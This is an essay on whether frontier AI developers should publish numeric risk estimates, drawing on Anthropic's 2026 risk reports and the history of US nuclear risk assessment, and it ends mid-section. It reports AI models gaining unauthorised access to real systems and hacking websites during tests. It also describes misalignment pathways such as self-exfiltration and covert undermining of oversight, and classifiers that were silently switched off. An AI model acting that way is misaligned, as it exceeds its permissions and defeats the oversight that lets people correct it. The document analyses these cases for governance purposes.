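# Published AI Risk Numbers: Transparency, Accountability and Comparison Between Developers

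## What a risk number is and what AI developers publish now

A published AI risk number is a figure that a developer of advanced AI gives for how likely its systems are to cause a defined catastrophe, or for the highest likelihood it would accept. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have set limits of this kind since the 1980s. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish a good deal about the dangers of their products, but mostly in words and test results. These dangers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some researchers and governance groups want figures as well, and their proposals depend on a few distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday talk about risk.

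### The parts of a risk estimate

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows engineering standards in defining risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a defined harm over a defined period and how large the harm would be. In an invented example, a developer announces that, with its present safeguards, there is a 0.4% chance that criminals will use its model over the next twelve months in a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. This estimate specifies the event, its severity, the period, the probability and the conditions, which here are the present safeguards.

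If any of these parts changes, the number may change even though the danger stays the same. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) convert this into one such event in 114,155 plane-years, which sounds quite different. The number also depends on which event is counted. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. The regulator later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall limit barely changed, since the earlier limits added up to 90 in a million, but comparing 30 with 100 would suggest that it had tripled.

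Some of these choices are awkward for AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period would fit the business year, but a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year estimate would miss it. US nuclear limits cover people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within fifty miles for risk to society. An AI company sells its service worldwide, so its estimate may have to count harm anywhere. The company also needs a rule about which causes of harm to include. A malicious user's attack would presumably count, while the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI might not.

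### Estimates, tolerances and capability thresholds

A numeric risk tolerance is the highest estimated risk, stated as a number, that a developer or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues call it a risk threshold. A tolerance is a decision, not a factual claim like an estimate, so people can object to it even when every fact behind it is correct.

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, give a fictional example of the same danger. In it, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for language models, must be protected by a specified level of security so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. The 1% is the numeric tolerance, and the invented estimate of 0.4% would fall within it. The 60% score is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards and is used as a stand-in for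 risk.

A test score is an imperfect stand-in for risk because it doesn't measure how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, or how well society has prepared. High ability therefore does not always mean high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

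To turn a test score into a yearly probability, analysts need a risk model, a set of scenarios and quantities from which they calculate the estimate. Nuclear engineers build theirs using probabilistic risk assessment, which involves breaking an accident into steps, giving each a probability and combining them. Because there are few AI incidents to count, AI risk modellers rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability judgements from specialists. Campos and colleagues imagine a survey asking which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a crime group's chance of deploying malware inside a large American company by ten percentage points. Experts will disagree about that, so a careful analyst adds a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when the inputs or assumptions change.

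Some details in a risk model are information hazards, meaning true information that would help someone cause harm if it were public. One answer is tiered disclosure, which gives the public, reviewers and regulators different amounts of detail from the same assessment. Another is external review, in which an outside body assesses the developer's work using non-public material, as METR did.

### Absolute and marginal risk

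Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's systems, whatever other developers do. In the hypothetical case it is 0.4% a year, even if most of the criminals who used the developer's model could have succeeded with a rival's.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the tools already available. If the yearly chance of an attack of a given scale, by any means, is 2% without the system and 2.1% with it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

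Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk usually suits dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, while a danger that AI creates has no earlier level to subtract. They insist that the increase be stated in percentage points or deaths, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Developers also use different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found them measuring against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, and each adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, ten releases add a full point even though no single report may look alarming. Koessler and colleagues also warn against baselines that include the systems competitors are expected to release, because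 every company could then excuse its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's periodic risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so readers can at least compare the two.

### From the Seoul commitments to late 2026

The current practice took shape around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, signed up to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company that had not already published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, agreed to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would set out when severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable".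 In the most extreme case, according to a UK government press release, a company whose safeguards could not keep risk below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The signatories remained free to choose how to define a threshold. The text, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, allows "estimates of risk" alongside model capabilities, safeguards, deployment contexts and other factors. Governments went a little further toward a common standard when 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

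Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their first frameworks on capability thresholds. By February 2025 these were the most common kind of threshold, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Ziosi and colleagues found the same in April 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition applies during development, and the framework gives no figure for it. OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May to align its practice with Californian and European rules, but kept the earlier framework as the foundation.

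Developers usually rate overall risk in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can see from this change that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold, or what yearly probability would still count as low. Limits on risk can also be set in words, such as proceeding only when risk is low, but Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use such limits.

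### The case for stating numbers

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* starts from the claim that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a risk tolerance, whether or not it realises this. The post reconstructs an argument that SaferAI says it encountered often. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a scenario with more than a million deaths remains quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because the risk of inaction seems at least as high. At that point they disagree about how much risk people should accept, which more testing of the model cannot settle. SaferAI argues that outsiders cannot challenge a tolerance that is left unstated. Stated figures would also let people compare AI with other hazardous industries and weigh its risks against its benefits.

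Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI put more weight on how companies behave. A risk tolerance can use the same unit for different dangers, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, whereas capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide after an unwelcome result that it was acceptable all along. Companies remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the regulator prescribes the level of risk and not the method.

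Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions, because tests of a model are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. A company should first define its risk tolerance, then build risk models, then work out the level of ability at which estimated risk would exceed the tolerance without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. They want the tolerance to inform decisions but not determine them as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. Exceeding the tolerance might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold that was too lax according to its own risk estimate, if the ability brought substantial benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate.

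Campos and colleagues want the risk tolerance stated explicitly and treated as a ceiling. They prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept a numeric probability for a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. One weakness of multiplying is that a 1% chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% chance of $500 billion both give an expected loss of $5 million, though few people would regard them as the same danger. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths.

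Campos and colleagues derive two measurable quantities from the tolerance: an indicator of risk, usually the model's ability, and an indicator of how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of tolerance, ability and safeguards determines the third. At a given tolerance, a more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards, and a developer that cannot achieve them must pause development. The tolerance can also be divided among different risks. A company that wants to improve its model's coding may allot more of its permitted risk to cyberattacks, which leaves less for everything else.

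Both groups hold that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have greater legitimacy, and that companies should begin in the meantime. They differ over how far to rely on uncertain estimates. The discretion that Koessler and colleagues allow is sensible when estimates are poor, but a company could use it to set aside the estimates it dislikes. A binding ceiling removes that option but gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate, which Koessler and colleagues count among the main objections to risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues concede that quantifying the link between capabilities and risk remains difficult with present methods.

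### The industry's reasons for caution

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on 7 February 2025, three days before Campos and colleagues released their proposal. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds offer the most direct link between a limit and its effect on society, but explains why developers find them hard to use. Aviation regulators can draw on records of past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and its systems may fail in ways nobody has seen. Analysts would also have to model how complicated technology interacts with the people and institutions around it. Finally, setting a threshold requires value judgements about trade-offs, which the Forum thinks call for discussion among many parties rather than a decision by one company.

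The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, but grants that on their own they may not account for how people use a system after release. It objects to relying on risk numbers now, but expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods arrive. Koessler and colleagues say much the same. The brief sets no test for when a method would be robust enough, so a developer could agree with all of it and still postpone publishing a number indefinitely.

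### Three claimed gains and one doubt

Advocates of publishing risk numbers say outsiders could use them to check whether a developer keeps its promises, compare developers, and see how much risk a company accepts in return for the benefits of its systems. The main doubt is whether figures from different companies would mean the same thing, because estimates made by incompatible methods cannot be compared, even if they look exact.

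Methods for modelling AI risk are unsettled. Participants at the 2025 summit in France had trouble translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: insights from the AI Action Summit* attributes the variety of approaches to uncertainty about risk modelling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compared two leading ways of building risk models, drew on a workshop of 22 experts, and set out an agenda of open questions. On the danger of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

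## How a stated number makes a safety promise checkable

A developer making a safety promise commits to staying within a limit and defines the event the limit covers. It then estimates how likely the event is, compares the estimate with the limit, and acts if the estimate is too high. Which of these steps an outsider can check depends on whether the limit is a word, a capability threshold or a number.

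Suppose a developer promises to keep the risk of a major cyberattack "low". Outsiders can confirm that it made the promise and later published an assessment. They cannot check whether the risk is low, because the developer both estimates the risk and defines "low", and it can choose the definition after seeing the estimate. Any promise to act if the risk exceeds "low" may also go untested, because the developer never has to act if it always finds the risk to be low.

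A capability threshold is easier for outsiders to check. If the developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 60% on a public hacking test, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test and see whether the developer added them. Many thresholds describe an ability in words, though, and those are open to dispute, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold showed. Even an undisputed score doesn't show how much risk a model at 59% poses.

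Suppose the developer in the invented example, which estimated a 0.4% yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack, has promised to stay below 1%. A reader can check that the estimate is below the limit and that both figures refer to the same event and period. If a later estimate comes out at 1.3%, the reader can also check whether the company did what it had promised. The reader still doesn't know whether 0.4% is right, since a stated number helps far more in checking whether a developer kept to its own limit than in checking whether its estimate is true.

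### Ratings in words

Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 show how much an outsider can learn from risk ratings given in words. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rates two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and their help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Readers can rank these ratings, but the ratings give no probability or time period.

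The report does give a figure for severity. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The footnote doesn't include a baseline, so this could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 10% to 15%.

Anthropic uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, not the total risk from Anthropic's own systems. A reader needs to know this before comparing the rating with another company's.

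### The August breakdown

In August Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from misaligned computations in its models. Most of the argument concerns misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and does harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as undermining safety research or a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic divided this into three kinds and split each into three factors:

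Risk from one kind = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The three results are then added together. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) fills in the terms in its main claims, as follows.

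| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Likely |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the terms. That is fair, but the breakdown helped him say where he disagreed. He rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate unknown pervasive misalignment, because a company that had not noticed such a problem would probably not have contained it.

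He also found a way to check verbal ratings without numbers. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. A sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part, so the total could not have been "very low".

Ranges would have allowed a wider spread of results. For example, invented figures for unknown pervasive misalignment over one year might put the probability that it exists at 0.1% to 2%, the chance that it leads to catastrophe if nothing stops it at 1% to 10%, and the share left unmitigated at 25% to 45%. Multiplying the low ends gives 2.5 in a million, and the high ends give 900 in a million.

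A reader could check that multiplication and see which factor changed in the next report. If the company's limit were 100 in a million, the reader could also see that it fell within the range, and ask whether it applied to the middle of the range or to the top. The reader could also measure how much Mowshowitz's objection affects the result. Raising the unmitigated share from 45% to 95% roughly doubles the upper figure, whereas the choice between 1% and 10% for the second factor changes the result tenfold.

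Numbers would also show how much the overall risk depends on one assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose the claim has a 95% chance of being true, and the yearly risk is 100 in a million if it is true and 10,000 in a million if it is false. The overall risk is then 595 in a million, and 500 of that comes from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely. Readers could not see this from a chain of verbal ratings that starts with "unlikely" and ends with "low".

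### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, with information up to 15 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises incidents disclosed between those dates. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. In all these cases, the testers had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards.

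Anthropic cited such incidents as its reason for the higher misalignment rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company also said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the new rating reflected uncertainty. Mowshowitz thought "low" was right for much the same reason, because even a reader who accepted all the claims should allow for errors in the reasoning behind them.

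A single word cannot show whether a risk has grown or only become more uncertain. If Anthropic's estimate had widened from 10–100 in a million to 10–1,000 in a million, readers could have seen that the company still thought the old figures possible but could no longer rule out much worse ones.

The decision was also disputed within the company. Anthropic had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check the draft for omissions and misstatements. The resulting review, which Anthropic published, describes the change of rating as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. With figures, they would have known whether they disagreed about the danger or only about which word fitted it.

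The two ratings also cover different things. The February analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, and the August one on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Between the two, Anthropic renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Readers would have had to compare two numbers with the same caution, because a change in the estimate could come from the models, the definition or the evidence.

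### The missing filters

The August report also disclosed that one of the February ratings had been wrong. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the suspicious traffic without going back to the raw transcripts.

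Anthropic then used another model to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk: 757 from the company's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other problems of this kind it doesn't know about. It now rates the biological risk from its February models as "low" instead of "very low".

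Even if Anthropic had published a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 in February, no outsider could have shown that the estimate left out a whole group of users, because Anthropic itself had not considered the feedback platforms.

In February, Anthropic listed among its protections the manual vetting of users who were exempt from the classifiers. The contractors were in effect exempt, but outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic later said that many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Its safety promise might have been easier to check if it had instead published an input such as the percentage of traffic that the classifiers screened. Someone would have had to measure that percentage platform by platform, and an auditor could have repeated the measurement.

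### Why a quiet record proves little

Waiting to see what happens usually won't show whether an estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe was true. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a critic puts it at 1 in 100, and five years pass without one. The probability of five such years is 0.9999⁵, or 99.95%, if the developer is right, and 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, if the critic is right. Because this record was likely under both estimates, someone who began by thinking them equally credible should now give the developer only about a 51% chance of being right.

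At that rate, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the developer's figure by twenty to one. Pooling companies' records helps only a little. If ten developers made the same claim, five years would supply fifty developer-years, and the probability of a clean record would be 99.5% on the developers' figure and 60.5% on the critic's. A catastrophe in one developer's first five years would be strong evidence for the critic, whose figure makes it about 98 times as likely, but the evidence would come too late to be useful.

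So the way to check the estimate is to check its inputs, many of which concern events that are common or that testers can cause. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring misses fewer than 1% of a model's harmful actions. A tester can plant 300 such actions. If the real miss rate were 1% or higher, the monitor would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300. An afternoon of testing might therefore provide better evidence about the monitor than decades without a catastrophe would provide about the overall risk.

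The planted actions have to resemble real ones, and the monitor has to run where the real ones occur. Anthropic's biological classifiers could have passed every accuracy test during the eleven months in which they screened none of the contractors' conversations.

Incidents can also test the inputs to a risk estimate. Anthropic argues that the risk is "low" partly because a misaligned model would have to make repeated attempts to do serious harm, and the company would probably catch at least one. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. This is a reason to ask for a measured detection rate, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's internal monitoring is equally weak.

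Checks of this kind require access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the reasoning but not the records behind it.

### Numbers that do not measure harm

Some developers' promises contain figures that are easier for outsiders to check than a probability of catastrophe, but less informative about danger. In its August 2025 risk management framework, Elon Musk's company xAI set numeric conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests it is supposed to refuse) and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

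These pass marks make the comparison easy, since a model that answers 7% of the restricted queries fails. But xAI did not derive them from a level of harm. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who rephrases a request twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The damage depends on who is asking, what they get and what else they need. A company could meet the standard in every release while the risk grew, because each new model's rare answers might be more useful to an attacker than the previous model's.

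In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. An auditor with access to the company's logs could check this quite precisely. Outsiders would struggle to do so because they don't usually know when training ended.

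In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the promise inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI systems began improving themselves in earnest. The waiting periods would then total 84 days. Anthropic could keep this promise without anyone learning how much risk it had removed.

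### When the developer rewrites the promise

A developer that sets its own limit can also change it. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

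Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to follow its recommendations where it can be confident that rivals are doing the same, but this condition adds another judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

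Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected in October that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. One was holding back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is evidence that the company will accept commercial losses for safety, but outsiders can't tell from it what level of risk would make the company wait again.

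Without a stated number, readers could not tell how large the change was. They knew that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to "acceptable" risk, but not what level had counted as acceptable or how much more risk the company might now tolerate. They could see that the policy had changed, because Anthropic announced and explained the change. The company also publishes marked-up copies showing what changed in each later version, up to version 3.4, which was still current on 2 December 2026. A number would probably not have prevented the change. If the old policy had capped the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 regardless of competitors, the argument about careless rivals would have applied equally to that cap, and Anthropic could have removed it on the same day.

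A numeric limit might have made more difference to a less prominent revision. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, instead covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts such a project would need. The new threshold is harder to reach in that respect but easier to reach on severity, because it now includes weapons with effects only comparable to those of COVID-19.

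The Next Web notes that the wording mattered in August, when Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Readers cannot tell whether the new threshold allows more risk than the old one or just describes the same danger better.

If Anthropic had set a numeric risk tolerance that both thresholds had to meet, it would have had to argue that the new wording still kept risk within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the company could defend the revision if models that "significantly help" attackers raised the yearly risk to 1 in 50,000, but not if they raised it to 1 in 2,000, unless it also raised the tolerance or lowered its risk estimate. Lowering the estimate would be more tempting, because outsiders find it harder to recognise as a concession.

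Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or get around it. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules on good evidence, since otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he wants them to meet a much higher standard before doing so, especially when a release is pending, and to make some real sacrifices even when they think the rule is foolish.

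## Nuclear power's experience of publishing risk estimates

American nuclear power has the longest public record of catastrophe estimates. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published estimates of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they might do. Just over three years later it told Congress that the overall risk figure was unreliable. It kept the method, though, and later set numeric safety goals, asked every plant for its own estimate, and graded safety failings by how much they raised the risk.

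A 1957 study gave the US government an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability of one, according to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor, started a study to estimate that probability. Congress was considering at the time whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The study was published in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400.

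### Event trees and fault trees

Since no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, the team relied on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one mishap and traces what might happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes, joining them with "and" gates where all the causes must occur and "or" gates where one is enough.

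In an invented example, a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in twenty years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start. Each has a 2% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops both. The fault tree for "no emergency power" has an "and" gate for two separate failures (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004) and an "or" gate that adds the shared cause (0.001), which makes 0.0014. The event tree then asks whether engineers restore power before the batteries run down. If they fail 10% of the time, the frequency of core damage by this route is:

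0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007, or 7 in a million per year

Adding up the estimates for all such routes gives the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core is severely damaged. An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would have calculated 2 in a million for this route.

### Comparisons with everyday risks

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC's press release emphasized more reassuring figures. It said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. The NRC's chairman called the study "objective and meaningful".

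Other government bodies were uneasy about how people would use these figures. The Environmental Protection Agency urged the NRC to keep close control of the study and to document any misuse quickly, according to an NRC record of their discussions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, published its own evaluation, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which disputed the NRC's position. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They included past critics and past defenders.

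### The Lewis review

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether WASH-1400's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its margins of error were "greatly understated". WASH-1400 lacked data on many components, used some faulty statistics and could not properly quantify shared causes of failure. It also made choices that raised its estimate, such as giving no credit for the ability of plant staff to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

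The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which made a rate above 1% per reactor per year unlikely. WASH-1400 estimated a rate 200 times lower than that. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that its method could ever give high confidence in a figure so far below the limit implied by operating experience.

The firm Science Applications compared the Lewis Committee's review with earlier ones for the utilities' research institute, EPRI. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that WASH-1400's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The firm's analysts therefore thought that reactors were safer than WASH-1400 had claimed, but also that it had overstated its precision.

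Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the presentation. They called the report inscrutable, because readers could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish, and found that its authors had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms of the draft. The executive summary, which most politicians and members of the public relied on, understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. Lewis told the NRC that it had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, not as a summary.

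The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. In the statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It also told its staff to:

- send out further copies of the study only with the Lewis review and the new statement attached;
- show the wide uncertainty whenever they compared the overall figure with other risks;
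- check which past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, though not as the main basis for a decision, and the NRC supported wider use of the method. News coverage left out much of this. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast the following week, opened with the statement that the government had found that some of its own reassurances about nuclear safety were unfounded. Lewis explained on the programme that the risk might have been overstated or understated.

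### What publication made possible

If WASH-1400 had stayed internal, Udall and the Union of Concerned Scientists could not have challenged it, and the NRC would have had little reason to commission the Lewis review. Publication therefore led to the correction, but only after more than three years, when the comparisons with everyday risks had already circulated widely. The correction also required a year of work by a committee and the cooperation of the NRC's staff, because the published volumes were too unclear for most readers to check.

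The study's details proved more useful than its headline figure. The team found that a check-valve weakness was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two main reactor types. By 1978 this had been dealt with at the affected reactors. The team also concluded that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed a good deal to the risk, although regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect this conclusion.

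On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the leak cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The accident combined all three neglected contributors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 had identified the weaknesses behind the accident, and the study's credibility recovered as a result. The warning had been public for more than three years, but publication alone had not made the regulator act on it.

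The NRC then put more effort into the method. It planned risk studies of individual plants to find their most dangerous accident sequences, as its *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program* describes. It also began to look for near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that, for a report published in 1982, analysts screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that had significantly raised the chance of core damage. The NRC still uses such near misses to improve its models.

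### The 1986 safety goals

In August 1986 the NRC stated how much risk from reactors it considered acceptable. It again compared reactors with everyday dangers, but this time the comparison set a target and made no claim about existing plants. The policy has two numeric goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
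- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

With the background rates the NRC uses, these goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. A 1983 trial version of the second goal averaged the cancer risk over fifty miles, which would have made the goal easier to meet by including many people at much lower risk.

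The goals guide the NRC's own rule-making and do not bind individual plants. They are hard to check directly, because an analyst has to model the weather, the spread of radioactive material, evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore added simpler objectives of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and no more than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. If 108 reactors each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, the country could expect a damaged core about once every 93 years.

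### An estimate for every plant

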